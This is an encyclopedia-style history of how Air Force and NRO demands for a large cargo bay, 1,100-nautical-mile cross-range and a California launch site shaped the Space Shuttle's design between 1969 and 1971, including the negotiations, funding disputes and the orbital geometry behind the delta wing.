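# Air Force requirements in the design of the Space Shuttle

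## NASA, the Air Force and the idea of a reusable spacecraft before 1969

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that the United States flew from 1981 to 2011. It had three main parts. The orbiter, a winged vehicle the size of a small airliner, carried the crew and cargo into orbit and then glided back to a runway. The external tank held the liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen for the orbiter's three main engines, and each flight needed a new tank. Two solid rocket boosters, attached to the sides of the tank, gave most of the thrust at liftoff and then parachuted into the ocean, where ships collected them for reuse.

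NASA, the American civilian space agency, ran the program but did not settle the design alone. Between 1969 and 1971 its managers accepted requirements from the US Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the country's spy satellites. The Air Force and NRO asked for a cargo hold large enough for their biggest satellites, an orbiter that could glide 1,100 nautical miles to either side of its orbital path during its return, and a second launch site in California. In return, NASA expected to launch their satellites and to have their support in Washington. The arrangement broke down after the Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986 and the military began moving its satellites back to ordinary rockets. Historians still disagree about how much of the Shuttle's cost and danger came from the military requirements.

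### The agencies and what they wanted

Congress meant NASA, founded in 1958, to be purely civilian. James David's *Spies and Shuttles* (2015) argues that circumstances nonetheless led it to mix its work with secret military and intelligence programs. NASA also launched many of its spacecraft on rockets derived from Air Force missiles, and its flights from Cape Canaveral in Florida used an Air Force test range. In February 1961, NASA and the Pentagon agreed that neither would start developing a new launch vehicle without first seeking the other's consent, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), a history published by NASA.

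By the late 1960s NASA's leaders needed a program to follow Apollo, which was about to land astronauts on the Moon. The Air Force needed dependable launches for its communications, weather and missile-warning satellites, and many of its officers still hoped for astronauts of their own. The NRO, whose existence the government kept secret until 1992, needed to launch spy satellites that were quickly growing larger. The White House budget office, called the Bureau of the Budget until 1970 and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) afterwards, oversaw the spending of all three. Its staff wanted to spend less on space and suspected that machines could do most of what astronauts did for less money.

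Older histories often use "the Air Force" to mean the whole military side. Dwayne Day, in The Space Review's *The spooks and the turkey*, separates the Air Force from the NRO and from the Pentagon's directorate for research and engineering, which oversaw advanced technology. He finds too little evidence to tell whether the Air Force and the NRO held the same view of the Shuttle. Air Force record-keeping deteriorated in the mid-1960s, and when he wrote, the NRO would neither confirm nor deny that it held any papers on the subject. Accounts of the military's motives therefore rely heavily on memoirs and interviews.

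### Polar orbits and the California coast

The plane of a satellite's orbit stays nearly fixed relative to the stars while the Earth turns underneath it, so a satellite in a polar orbit, which passes near both poles, crosses a different strip of ground on each circuit. A low orbit takes about 90 minutes, during which the Earth turns about 22 degrees, and in a day or so the strips spread around the whole globe. This made polar orbits suitable for photographing the Soviet Union, a very wide country with much of its territory in the far north.

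The first spy satellites showed how useful such orbits were. In August 1960 a single flight of Corona, a joint CIA and Air Force program, returned film covering more than a fifth of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Earlier that year, American intelligence had forecast that the Soviet Union might have up to 450 intercontinental missiles by mid-1963. By September 1961, after studying film from four successful flights, analysts had cut the forecast to between 75 and 125 launchers and estimated that 10 to 25 were already in place. President Johnson said in 1967 that this kind of knowledge alone was worth ten times what the whole space program had cost. Heppenheimer counts more than two hundred reconnaissance launches between 1959 and 1970.

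The Air Force launched its reconnaissance satellites from Vandenberg Air Force Base, on the California coast, where rockets could fly south over thousands of miles of open ocean. A rocket launched due east from Cape Canaveral, Florida, can carry more because the Earth's rotation gives it extra speed, but its orbit never goes farther north than the Cape's latitude, about 28 degrees. To reach a polar orbit directly, a rocket must fly north or south. From Florida, a failed launch to the north might fall on the Carolinas, and one to the south might drop secret equipment on Cuba. Vandenberg's southward launches were safer, but they got no help from the Earth's rotation and so could lift less. A Shuttle that carried spy satellites would therefore need a launch site in California as well as one in Florida, which proved expensive.

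### Two canceled projects for military astronauts

The Air Force had tried twice in the 1960s to put its own crews in orbit. Its first attempt, Dyna-Soar (short for "dynamic soaring"), began in 1957 as a one-man glider with triangular wings. A Titan rocket would launch it, and the pilot would fly it back to land on a runway, much as the orbiter later did. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara canceled it on December 10, 1963, nearly two years before its first planned orbital flight.

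Explanations for Dyna-Soar's cancellation differ in emphasis. Houchin (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Dyna-Soar*, holds that the glider could have flown and that the Air Force failed above all to persuade McNamara of its military value. A shift toward orbital flight had also put it in competition with NASA's crewed capsules and the NRO's uncrewed satellites. Spires (2007), in *Beyond Horizons*, an Air Force history, gives more weight to money, because Dyna-Soar was already using more than half of the service's space research budget and planners expected it to cost $1 billion in all. The two accounts are compatible, since McNamara had complained that the Air Force worried about getting into and out of orbit without working out what it wanted to do there, and this made the expense hard to defend.

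On the same day, McNamara approved studies of a replacement, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL). It was a cylinder 41 feet long and 10 feet across, with a modified version of NASA's two-man Gemini capsule at one end. Two astronauts would work in it for 30 days at a time, in a polar orbit reached from Vandenberg. The Air Force and the NRO ran the program together, and its main payload was a reconnaissance camera with a six-foot mirror, designed to pick out details about nine inches across. Publicly, the government described MOL as a laboratory for experiments. President Johnson gave full approval in August 1965, and the following March the Air Force began building a new launch pad for it, Space Launch Complex 6.

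MOL's expected cost then doubled, from $1.5 billion to $3 billion, and its first crewed flight slipped from 1968 to 1972, while the Vietnam War was squeezing the budget of every other military program. Robert Mayo, President Nixon's budget director, proposed ending MOL. The Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep it, but Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, did not support them. His advisers feared that the death of one astronaut might ground the program for a long time and cripple reconnaissance. The same objection applied to any crewed vehicle carrying spy satellites. Nixon sided with Mayo, and the government announced the cancellation on June 10, 1969.

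Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard gave the chairmen of four congressional committees a fuller explanation in secret letters signed the day before (Department of Defense, 1969). Packard wrote that in 1965 only a crew had seemed able to operate the camera. Automatic operation had since become practical, and putting the same camera in an uncrewed satellite would save about $275 million in the 1970 budget year and $300 million in the next. The public would hear that the whole program was over, while work on the camera continued in secret. NASA's *55 Years Ago*, an anniversary article on MOL, attributes the cancellation partly to the obsolescence of the camera system, but Packard still wanted the camera. He granted that a crew would always add some flexibility and somewhat better performance, but he did not think this worth the cost.

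Seven of the MOL pilots transferred to NASA that August, and all of them eventually flew on the Shuttle. The Air Force closed the nearly finished launch pad at Vandenberg, where it would later prepare to launch Shuttles. It now had no crewed program of its own, so officers who still wanted military astronauts could get them only through NASA.

### The Titan III

After losing MOL, the Air Force still had the Titan III, a single-use (expendable) rocket that Dyna-Soar had helped to bring about. It had a two-stage liquid-fueled core, and its heavier versions had two very large solid-fuel motors strapped to the sides. Heppenheimer says the first operational version, which flew in 1965, could carry 23,000 pounds to low orbit and its successor 30,000. Spires gives a higher figure for the first version, up to 33,400 pounds. By either figure, the Titan III could carry most of what the Air Force and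 the NRO wanted to launch. It was also reliable, with 111 of 119 launches succeeding between 1964 and 1979.

The Titan III was also cheap compared with NASA's rockets. The Saturn I-B, the smaller of the Apollo rockets, could lift about 36,000 pounds, but in 1967 the President's Science Advisory Committee estimated that it cost about twice as much to launch as a Titan III model then in development with much the same lift. NASA chose the Titan III for its Viking probes to Mars. Heppenheimer reports that in the spring of 1970 Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development, acknowledged that NASA needed a shuttle for its space station but expected expendable rockets to meet the Air Force's needs for another decade. Hansen added that the Shuttle was not important enough to the Air Force for it to set aside any money.

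### A supply vehicle for a space station

NASA's appropriation peaked at $5.25 billion in the 1965 budget year and fell to $3.95 billion in 1969 and $3.70 billion in 1970, a drop of 30 percent in five years before inflation. Its own staff held steady at around 33,000, but by 1969 the number of people its contractors employed on NASA work had halved, from 377,000 to 186,000, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. The decline was due partly to the war in Vietnam and partly to the agency's own poor judgment. In the summer of 1967, amid riots in Newark and Detroit and as President Johnson asked for a tax increase, NASA's Houston center invited 28 companies to bid on a study of crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Congress, which was already cutting spending, saw an uncrewed Mars lander as the first step toward an extravagant crewed program and canceled it.

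Thomas Paine, who took over NASA in October 1968, responded to the decline with more ambitious plans. He wanted a 12-person space station in orbit by 1975, later expanded into a base for as many as a hundred people, with astronauts eventually going to Mars. Few others in Washington supported any of this. Budget Bureau staff wrote in an October 1968 paper that they saw little use for keeping people in orbit longer than 30 days except to prepare for a flight to another planet. In January 1969 a panel chaired by the physicist Charles Townes advised the incoming president against committing the country to a large station, to Mars or to new low-cost launchers. When Mayo asked agencies for savings that winter, Paine requested $198 million more but received a $45 million cut.

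The shuttle entered these plans as a way to supply the space station. The crew would need regular deliveries of food, air, equipment and replacements, and sending them all on expendable rockets would make the station very expensive to run. George Mueller, NASA's head of crewed spaceflight, argued for a reusable vehicle in a public talk in August 1968. Williamson, in *Developing the Space Shuttle*, treats the talk as the first public statement that such a vehicle was essential to whatever followed Apollo.

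Before the Air Force began studying reusable launchers in 1957, the Austrian engineer Eugen Sänger had imagined a rocket-powered bomber that would skip along the top of the atmosphere and land near where it took off. A reusable vehicle was difficult to design because it had to work as a powerful rocket, then as a spacecraft, then as a glider moving at more than five times the speed of sound, and finally as an aircraft slow enough to land. Unlike an expendable rocket, it also had to survive the heat and strain repeatedly. In 1966 a joint study by NASA and the Pentagon found no single design that would satisfy both.

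A reusable vehicle is expensive to develop and recovers that cost only through savings on each flight, so it has to fly often. NASA had made a similar calculation on a smaller scale when it considered adapting the Titan III to carry Apollo capsules. The conversion would have cost $250 million and broken even only after 17 launches, which implies a saving of about $15 million per launch. An entirely new vehicle would cost billions to develop. The Townes panel accepted that launch costs could fall substantially, but only with many more flights, and it did not recommend starting development.

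At the end of January 1969, NASA gave four companies $300,000 each to study designs for a vehicle whose basic mission was to resupply a space station. It was to carry 12 people or 25,000 pounds of cargo, in a hold of at least 3,000 cubic feet. The Shuttle that NASA eventually built had a hold 60 feet long and 15 feet wide, with a volume of about 10,600 cubic feet. The companies also had to sketch variants for cargoes of 5,000 to 50,000 pounds, but the instructions placed little emphasis on launching satellites.

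That left the shuttle dependent on a station that the White House had not approved. Williamson writes that by September 1970 NASA officials understood that neither the Nixon administration nor Congress would pay to develop both at once. If the shuttle went first, it would have no station to supply, and NASA would have to find other missions for it. The Air Force and the NRO regularly launched many satellites, but they already had a rocket to carry them.

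## How NASA accepted the Air Force's terms, 1969–1971

NASA began seeking the military as a user of the shuttle while it still hoped to build a space station. In February 1969 President Nixon asked for a plan for the years after Apollo, and the Space Task Group, a committee chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew, began work on it. On March 22 the group discussed whether NASA and the Pentagon could share one new launch vehicle. On April 4 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, sent terms for a joint study to Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force, who had been NASA's deputy administrator a few years earlier. *NASA, Post-Apollo and the Rise of the Space Shuttle* (Woods, 2003) describes Seamans as sympathetic to the agency's hopes but adds that few high-ranking Air Force officers favored a shuttle.

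NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of documents on the space program, includes the terms of the study. Each agency would first work out its own needs and the kind of vehicle that would best meet them. A joint group would then combine the two lists, judge which designs could serve both agencies, compare the costs and recommend one design. The group, co-chaired by George Mueller of NASA and Grant Hansen of the Air Force, had ten weeks and produced a three-volume secret report in June.

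The sharpest disagreement concerned cross-range, the distance an orbiter could glide to either side of its orbital path before landing. In June 1969 NASA wanted 250 to 400 nautical miles, enough to give the crew at least one chance every 24 hours to return to Cape Canaveral. The Air Force wanted 1,100 so that an orbiter could leave Vandenberg, circle the Earth once and land back at the base, which the Earth's rotation would by then have carried about that far east.

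In September 1969 the Space Task Group recommended a reusable vehicle that would support a wide range of missions for both agencies. Nixon did not commit to it. In his statement on space policy the following March, he offered only further studies, so NASA still had to find support for the program.

### Mueller's private meetings

During 1969 Mueller also met Air Force officials at his home in Georgetown. The guests included Hansen and Michael Yarymovych. In Jerry Grey's book *Enterprise*, Yarymovych recalled telling Mueller that the Air Force would support the Shuttle only if it got a large cargo hold and enough cross-range to return to Vandenberg after one orbit. Mueller knew that this meant giving up the short, straight wings proposed by Max Faget, the chief designer at NASA's Houston center, in favor of large triangular (delta) wings. According to Yarymovych, Mueller "had no choice" and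 agreed.

This account of the bargain, which historians often repeat, rests on one participant's memory, and documents from the following year do not support such a quick settlement. In January 1970 George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, was still treating cross-range as an open question. In December 1970, by Woods's account, NASA's written requirements still allowed for either a low or a high cross-range. Mueller had left by then, and if he did agree, his agreement did not bind his successors. Heppenheimer, who quotes the recollection in his history for NASA, also doubts that a conversation in Mueller's house could have settled the matter.

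John McLucas, who directed the NRO from March 1969 to December 1973, remembered the offer differently. In memoirs that Dwayne Day quotes in The Space Review, McLucas names John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, as its "point man on the shuttle." Foster consulted McLucas, and they agreed that the military should use the Shuttle only if it could carry their largest satellites. They then told NASA that the hold would have to be 60 feet long and 15 feet wide. Several officials may have made the same demand of NASA, so the accounts need not conflict. Yarymovych's position is also uncertain. Heppenheimer identifies him as an Air Force deputy assistant secretary, while Day writes that in the late 1960s he was a NASA employee assigned to Foster's office, where he worked on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. He may have changed jobs during 1969, but neither writer gives a date.

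### Why the Air Force had the stronger position

NASA needed to launch military satellites so that the Shuttle would fly often enough to look economical. According to Woods, planners expected military and intelligence satellites to make up about 34 percent of future space traffic. NASA also wanted the Air Force's support in Congress, which would make it harder for opponents to dismiss the Shuttle as a first step toward sending astronauts to Mars.

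The Air Force could wait because, even if the talks with NASA failed, it could still make all its launches with the Titan III and other expendable rockets. Hansen expected those rockets to suffice for another decade.

The Air Force did care about the result, however. Seamans told Low in January 1970 that he was very interested in the Shuttle as a national capability. In June, Air Force representatives told NASA that they were not considering improvements to their existing rockets, because they intended the Shuttle to replace them if it was large and capable enough. This fits Hansen's forecast, since rockets that would serve through the 1970s might not lift the larger satellites that the military expected in the 1980s. The Air Force had something to gain from a Shuttle built to its specifications and very little to gain from a smaller one, while NASA needed some kind of shuttle in either case.

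### The agreement of February 1970

On January 12, 1970, Paine wrote to Seamans proposing a cargo hold 15 feet in diameter and 60 feet long. NASA wanted the width for sections of a future space station, and the Air Force wanted the length for its satellites. Low met Seamans and Hansen on January 27, and his memorandum of the meeting, printed in NASA's collection, is the best surviving record of the negotiation at that level.

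Low told Seamans that he knew of two possible disagreements. One was whether to fix the vehicle's total weight at liftoff or the weight of its cargo. The other was cross-range, which Low proposed to handle by having the companies design two orbiters, one with low cross-range and one with high. Seamans accepted that the main purpose of the program was cheap transportation and that requirements such as cross-range had to be tested against it. He raised no serious objection but made no specific commitment. He said the Air Force had no money to spend on developing the Shuttle that year, and he pressed for a jointly chaired board to deal with military requirements.

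They also agreed that the Shuttle would be an unclassified program, as Apollo had been, but that the military could give its reasons for particular requirements in secret within the government. NASA could therefore publish the size of the payload bay and the shape of the wings but could not fully explain them, and later historians have had the same difficulty.

Paine and Seamans signed an agreement on February 17. Its stated goal was to cut the cost of operating in space to a tenth of that of existing rockets. NASA would manage development, and other countries might take part. A new NASA/Air Force Space Transportation System Committee would continuously review the program and make recommendations on its goals, operations, technology and resources. Each agency appointed four members, and the committee reported jointly to the NASA administrator and the Secretary of the Air Force. Hansen and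 Dale Myers, Mueller's successor, co-chaired it. The committee could only advise, so NASA kept the formal power to decide. But the Air Force now had equal representation on the committee where the agencies would discuss requirements, and the agreement did not oblige it to use the Shuttle.

Three days later NASA invited companies to compete for detailed design studies. In May a selection board that included Air Force members chose McDonnell Douglas and North American Rockwell, each of which received $8 million for 11 months' work. Each had to design two orbiters, one with 200 nautical miles of cross-range and one with 1,500. Faget's straight-wing orbiter could manage 230, enough for the lower figure. The higher figure exceeded the 1,100 that the Air Force had asked for. Heppenheimer compares it to a baseball player warming up with two bats, since engineers who had designed for 1,500 would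 find 1,100 easier. Requiring both designs also let NASA begin the studies without accepting or rejecting the Air Force's demand.

### The committee's first year

The committee met six times between May 28 and December 15, 1970. Its secretaries, William Moore of NASA and Lieutenant Colonel Donald Steelman of the Air Force, summarized the meetings in June 1971. Because both agencies endorsed the summary, it is stronger evidence than any of the memoirs for what the Air Force asked for and when.

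NASA asked the Air Force for 22 officers to work in its own offices, without reimbursement. The Air Force offered ten, and six were in place at the Houston and Huntsville centers a year later. The Air Force had influence regardless of how many officers it sent. At the second meeting, in June, its representatives said they needed a hold 60 feet by 15 feet and a vehicle able to put at least 40,000 pounds into a low polar orbit. They warned that if NASA built a smaller vehicle, they would keep a stock of expendable rockets, and the Shuttle would lose some of its economic appeal.

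At first, NASA suggested comparing the cost of a large Shuttle with that of a smaller one supplemented by a few expendable rockets, and the committee asked for a report. At the fourth meeting, on October 2, NASA announced that it would keep the large hold. It had earlier planned to carry 25,000 pounds to a space station's orbit and to give the orbiter jet engines so that it could fly under power to its runway. It now proposed removing those engines on regular flights, which would save enough weight to meet the Air Force's figure of 40,000 pounds. The Air Force replied that it would not accept the change until someone had analyzed its effects on safety and operations.

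At the same October meeting the Air Force gave a secret briefing on cross-range. The summary mentions only missions that would need a rapid response in a national crisis, a quick return from orbit or an emergency landing. In December the Air Force reported that about 30 percent of its missions would need both heavy cargo and high cross-range. It conceded that landing somewhere other than the launch site would reduce the cross-range needed, but a crew would then have to fly the orbiter back in stages or refuel it in the air. Unless studies showed this was practical, the Air Force wanted the full 1,100 nautical miles.

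Paine left in September, and Low became acting administrator. NASA postponed the space station, which had given the Shuttle its original purpose. According to Woods, senior officials met at Low's home on November 27 and agreed that NASA should probably stop designing the Shuttle around flights to a station and base it instead on a mission that better represented the needs of NASA and the Pentagon. Launching satellites was now the main argument for the program, which made the military's share of them more important.

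Heppenheimer illustrates the Air Force's power with an exchange from late 1970. Faget wrote to Houston's deputy director that NASA did not need a hold 15 feet wide, and that the Air Force seemed less firm about the width than about the length. He suggested trying for 12 feet. Three days later Major Patrick Crotty, one of the Air Force officers at Houston, replied that the Air Force "stands firm" on 15 feet. Crotty, a major, had overruled one of NASA's most senior engineers, but he was defending a width that was already an official requirement of the program. Paine himself had proposed it in January, so Faget was also at odds with his own headquarters.

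### The Williamsburg meeting

On January 19 and 20, 1971, NASA brought the Air Force and the companies studying the Shuttle to Williamsburg, Virginia, to set the requirements for the companies' designs. Heppenheimer writes that NASA "used the occasion to give the Air Force everything it wanted." Williamson gives the same figures for cargo and cross-range, and explains that NASA needed the Air Force's support in debates at the White House and in Congress.

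| Requirement | NASA's earlier position | Air Force request | Terms of January 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-range | 250–400 nautical miles | 1,100 nautical miles | 1,100 nautical miles |
| Cargo weight | 25,000 pounds to a space station's orbit | 40,000 pounds to low polar orbit | 40,000 pounds to polar orbit, or 65,000 due east from Florida |
| Cargo hold | 15 feet wide, for station sections | 60 feet long, for satellites | 15 by 60 feet |
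| Wings | Straight wings favored by Faget's group | Delta wings | Delta wings |

The two cargo weights describe the same vehicle, which could lift less on a polar flight from California.

NASA had settled some of these terms before the meeting. It had proposed the size of the cargo bay a year earlier and had offered the 40,000 pounds in October. Its main new concession at Williamsburg was cross-range, which meant adopting delta wings. Late in January NASA raised the planned thrust of the Shuttle's main engine from 415,000 to 550,000 pounds, because the vehicle was growing heavier and now had to carry up to 65,000 pounds.

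Neither Heppenheimer nor Williamson describes any promise the Air Force made at Williamsburg in return. Heppenheimer's sources for the meeting are a March 1971 article in *National Journal* and a later study by Scott Pace. Day criticizes him for relying heavily on published works for the military side of the story, but acknowledges that historians have few original documents. The committee's summary partly makes up for this, but it omits the contents of the secret briefings. Day believes that the requirements in the summary were the NRO's and that the committee passed them to NASA. He could not identify the Pentagon's main negotiators.

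NRO papers released since then have not settled the question. The Space Review reports that they are most informative about 1972 to 1981, after the bargain, and another article there notes that the record still lacks details of who made the earlier decisions and when. The figures that NASA accepted are well established, but accounts of what officials offered each other in private, and of how far either side was bluffing, rest on the memories of a few participants.

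### Who paid for what

Under the arrangement that emerged, NASA would pay to develop the Shuttle, and the Air Force would pay for its own launch site at Vandenberg. In April 1972, Foster confirmed in a letter to NASA that NASA would provide the general facilities at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Defense Department would provide those at Vandenberg toward the end of the decade. Both sites would be open to all users.

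The two agencies divided smaller costs the same way. When NASA asked in 1970 about testing Shuttle designs at the Air Force's Arnold engineering center in Tennessee, the Air Force replied that it had no money for the work in that year's budget and that NASA would have to pay for any tests. It proposed two $300,000 studies, attached to NASA's contracts, of how the Shuttle would perform military missions. The Air Force did, however, give NASA an advanced hydrogen-fueled engine that it had funded at Pratt & Whitney since 1967, and its engineers passed the technology on to the other two companies competing to build the Shuttle's main engine.

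Accounts conflict on how much the Air Force would contribute to the Shuttle's cost. Heppenheimer writes that it would pay nothing for development or production yet have free and effectively exclusive use of one or more orbiters. He compares the agreement to one between "a superpower and a banana republic." NASA's document collection describes the February 1970 agreement as establishing equal participation in investment and operations, but the text it prints contains no such provision and mentions money only as a subject for the committee to review. According to an NRO document quoted by Gizmodo, the Air Force "contributed funds" to the Shuttle's development during the 1970s, but the quoted passage gives neither an amount nor a year. McLucas recalled being willing to provide some fairly modest funding.

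Statements from the time suggest that Heppenheimer is right about development but goes too far about free orbiters. Seamans told the Senate in March 1971 that the military's investment would be small for two or three years, after which it would need major funding to equip its own fleet. In June 1974 James Fletcher, by then NASA's administrator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense that Pentagon reviewers were questioning plans to buy orbiters for military use. He said the Pentagon had agreed to those plans, for planning purposes, when Nixon approved the program. In 1971, then, NASA could reasonably expect the military to buy some orbiters eventually, but it had no binding promise.

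### What NASA received

NASA's main public benefit from accepting the Air Force's terms was Seamans's testimony to the Senate space committee on March 30, 1971, ten weeks after Williamsburg. He said the Defense Department supported developing the Shuttle if studies by NASA and the Air Force showed that it was feasible and offered the expected savings and performance. He thought they would, and in that case the Air Force would strongly recommend going ahead. Once the Shuttle was in service, he expected it to launch "essentially all DOD payloads" and the Air Force to phase out its expendable rockets, with the possible exception of very small ones such as the Scout, which could put about 425 pounds into orbit.

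This was a substantial endorsement, but the conditions left the Air Force free to change its mind. It had not yet agreed to give up the Titan III. McLucas, who ran the NRO at the time, later wrote that he had never intended the Shuttle to become the only way to launch major satellites. Seamans's phrase covered the whole Defense Department, and he may have promised more than the NRO wanted to deliver. Day suggests that the Air Force may have agreed to move all its satellites to the Shuttle while the NRO did not, but he found no document that settles the question.

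NASA also needed votes in the Senate, where Walter Mondale, a Minnesota Democrat, was trying to remove funding for the Shuttle and the space station from its budget. In the summer of 1970 the programs very narrowly survived votes in both the Senate and the House. Nixon then vetoed the spending bill that included NASA because the Senate had added $400 million for other programs, so the Senate had to consider it again. On December 7 Mondale's amendment failed 26 to 50. He tried again in 1971 and lost 22 to 64, then lost 21 to 61 in 1972. His share of the vote fell from about 34 percent in 1970 to about 26 percent in both 1971 and 1972.

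Heppenheimer attributes the collapse of the opposition to NASA's success in winning Air Force support and its decision to postpone the station. The dates suggest that postponing the station mattered more. The December 1970 vote took place six weeks before NASA accepted the Air Force's terms at Williamsburg and nearly four months before Seamans testified. Senators could have known that the Air Force was involved, since the agencies had signed their agreement in February, but they could also have known it in the summer, when the vote was close. Between the summer and December, NASA postponed the station and canceled two Moon landings, and Paine, who had publicly criticized the administration for cutting NASA's budget, left the agency.

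Low also changed NASA's argument, telling Congress that uncrewed spacecraft alone could justify the Shuttle and that approving it would not commit the country to a huge program of human spaceflight. This answered the senators who feared a costly trip to Mars. It would have done so without the Air Force, although military satellites made the claim more believable. Woods notes that rising unemployment also led many members of the House to favor more public spending. In 1971 John Wydler, a New York Republican, defended the Shuttle in the House as a way to give Americans productive work.

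John Pastore of Rhode Island is the only senator Heppenheimer names as changing sides in December. He gave a reason unrelated to defense, telling his colleagues that both the House and the Senate had already decided the matter. Other senators may have had the Air Force in mind without saying so, but Heppenheimer quotes none who said it changed their vote.

The 1971 vote is a better test of the effect of military backing, because by then NASA had accepted the terms and Seamans had testified. Mondale received four fewer votes than in December, and NASA's side gained 14. But ten more senators voted in 1971 than in 1970, so some of that gain may reflect attendance. The station's absence and the weak job market were also still helping NASA. By the 1972 vote Nixon had approved the Shuttle, which gave Republican senators another reason to support it. Military backing may have enlarged NASA's majorities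 in 1971 and 1972, but the vote counts don't isolate its effect, and it came too late to explain the first clear victory.

By the summer of 1971, NASA had accepted the Air Force's terms and largely won over the Senate, but the Office of Management and Budget was still challenging the cost of the Shuttle, and Nixon had not yet agreed to build it.

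## The cross-range requirement and the delta wing

The 1,100-nautical-mile cross-range that NASA accepted at Williamsburg comes from simple geometry. Its effect on the Shuttle is harder to establish, because the Air Force's requirement was not the only argument for delta wings. Some engineers wanted them so that pilots could keep control during the descent, while others at NASA kept drawing orbiters with straight wings until the middle of 1971.

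### One orbit from Vandenberg

During a 90-minute polar orbit from Vandenberg, the Earth turns about 22.6 degrees to the east. A degree of longitude spans 60 nautical miles at the equator and shrinks with the cosine of the latitude. At Vandenberg, which is 34.7 degrees north, the cosine is 0.82, so the base would have moved 22.6 × 60 × 0.82, or roughly 1,110 nautical miles.

The orbiter could fly a slightly shorter path than the one along the parallel. For an orbit directly over the poles, the angular distance d from the orbital path to the base satisfies sin d = cos 34.7° × sin 22.6°, so d is 18.4 degrees, or about 1,100 nautical miles. The result is approximate because the climb and the glide home add time to the flight, but it matches the Air Force's figure.

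By contrast, an orbiter launched due east from Cape Canaveral travels in nearly the same direction as the ground below, so after one orbit it would pass within about 110 nautical miles of the Cape.

A crew in polar orbit could also get home with less cross-range by waiting. Successive passes cross Vandenberg's latitude about 1,100 nautical miles apart. Twice a day the Earth's rotation carries the base under the orbital path, and each time one pass must come within 550 nautical miles of it. Only a crew that had to reach Vandenberg on a particular orbit, above all the first, needed the full 1,100 miles. NASA assumed that a crew could wait when it set its own, much lower figure.

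### Reasons for landing after one orbit

Heppenheimer, in his history for NASA, traces the Air Force's interest in such short flights to two crises in which film from spy satellites arrived too late. The satellites of the 1960s were good at following the slow construction of missile sites, but they were little use in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, did not recall their playing any part. In August 1968 a Corona satellite photographed Soviet troops massing to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film reached Washington after the invasion had taken place. An earlier capsule from the same satellite had shown nothing alarming.

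A shuttle might do better by flying one orbit and landing with film exposed less than an hour before. On a polar flight from Vandenberg, it would pass a couple of hundred miles east of Moscow a little over an hour after liftoff and be back in California about half an hour later. However, it could photograph only one strip of the Soviet Union in a single orbit, and it would have to be ready for launch when the crisis came.

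Electronic cameras soon offered a better solution. In 1969 Willard Boyle and George Smith of Bell Labs invented the charge-coupled device, a chip that turns an image into an electrical signal. A satellite with such a camera could send its pictures by radio and stay in orbit for years. The first American spy satellite to transmit its pictures this way flew in December 1976, more than four years before the first Shuttle launch.

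Air Force planners also hoped to use the shuttle to seize a Soviet satellite. Because the Soviet Union might defend its satellites with a weapon, they wanted the shuttle to land before anyone noticed that one was missing. The crew would have had little more than an hour to catch the satellite, secure it in the hold and close the doors. NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, an online history of the first mission, describes other uses for a single orbit, such as releasing a reconnaissance satellite or retrieving a faulty one, and also says the haste was meant to avoid Soviet detection.

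The evidence for the plan to seize satellites is thin. Heppenheimer bases this part of his account on Scott Pace's study, an interview with a NASA manager, and his own 1997 conversations with John Pike, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists. The joint committee's summary of its 1970 meetings does not explicitly mention the idea, though it lists rapid responses to a crisis, which might include seizing satellites.

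NASA shared the concern about emergencies. If something failed on the way to orbit, the crew's best course might be to circle the Earth once and land. After a launch due east from Cape Canaveral, the orbiter could land at any of several places in the United States, but after a polar launch from Vandenberg it would come back over the Pacific. Leroy Day, who had led NASA's Shuttle task group, said in a 1983 interview that with Faget's straight wings "you'd be in the water when you came back." He said reaching land would take "quite a few hundred miles" of cross-range, so safety alone may not have required the full 1,100 miles. His example also depended on polar launches from California, which were planned mainly for spy satellites.

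National Reconnaissance Office staff had been discussing the expensive turns that Shuttle planners were adding to launches to keep crews from flying over the Soviet Union. Major Harold Coyle asked a colonel named Ralph Ford about this and reported his answer to Robert Naka, a senior NRO official. Ford said that the main purposes of cross-range were crew safety and flexibility in choosing orbits, and that avoiding Soviet territory during launch was "purely a side benefit." The exchange appears in a top-secret NRO memorandum, *Manned Space Flights Over the Soviet Union, MOL/STS* (1971). A website that reproduces the memorandum presents it as evidence of the opposite, that the military wanted cross-range so that the Shuttle could avoid Soviet territory.

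Coyle wrote his memorandum on August 24, 1971, two years after the Air Force first asked for 1,100 nautical miles and seven months after NASA agreed. It records one officer's explanation secondhand, so it is not conclusive evidence of what the planners had in mind in 1969. But Ford was speaking privately to a colleague and had no need to reassure the public, and he still put the crew's safety first. That makes it harder to treat the emergency landing as a cover story for secret missions.

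### How lift produces cross-range

An orbiter reentering the atmosphere turns as an airplane does, by banking so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. Lift also holds it up in thinner air, where it loses speed more slowly. An orbiter with a higher lift-to-drag ratio can therefore turn more sharply and for longer, so its cross-range rises faster than the ratio. A NASA comparison that Heppenheimer reproduces gives a ratio of 0.5 for a straight-wing orbiter, whose lift is half its drag, and 1.7 for one with delta wings.

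The shape of the wings sets only the upper limit of the lift-to-drag ratio. The ratio also depends on the angle of attack, the angle between the direction the orbiter points and the direction it moves through the air. At a large angle, the orbiter meets the air with its broad underside, and drag exceeds lift. Lowering the nose reduces drag much more than lift.

To achieve a cross-range of 1,100 nautical miles, the orbiter would have to enter the atmosphere at an angle of attack of 30 degrees or less, according to *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*, a paper by Young, Underwood and other engineers at NASA and Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter. For missions that needed less cross-range, the designers chose 40 degrees because it kept the vehicle cooler.

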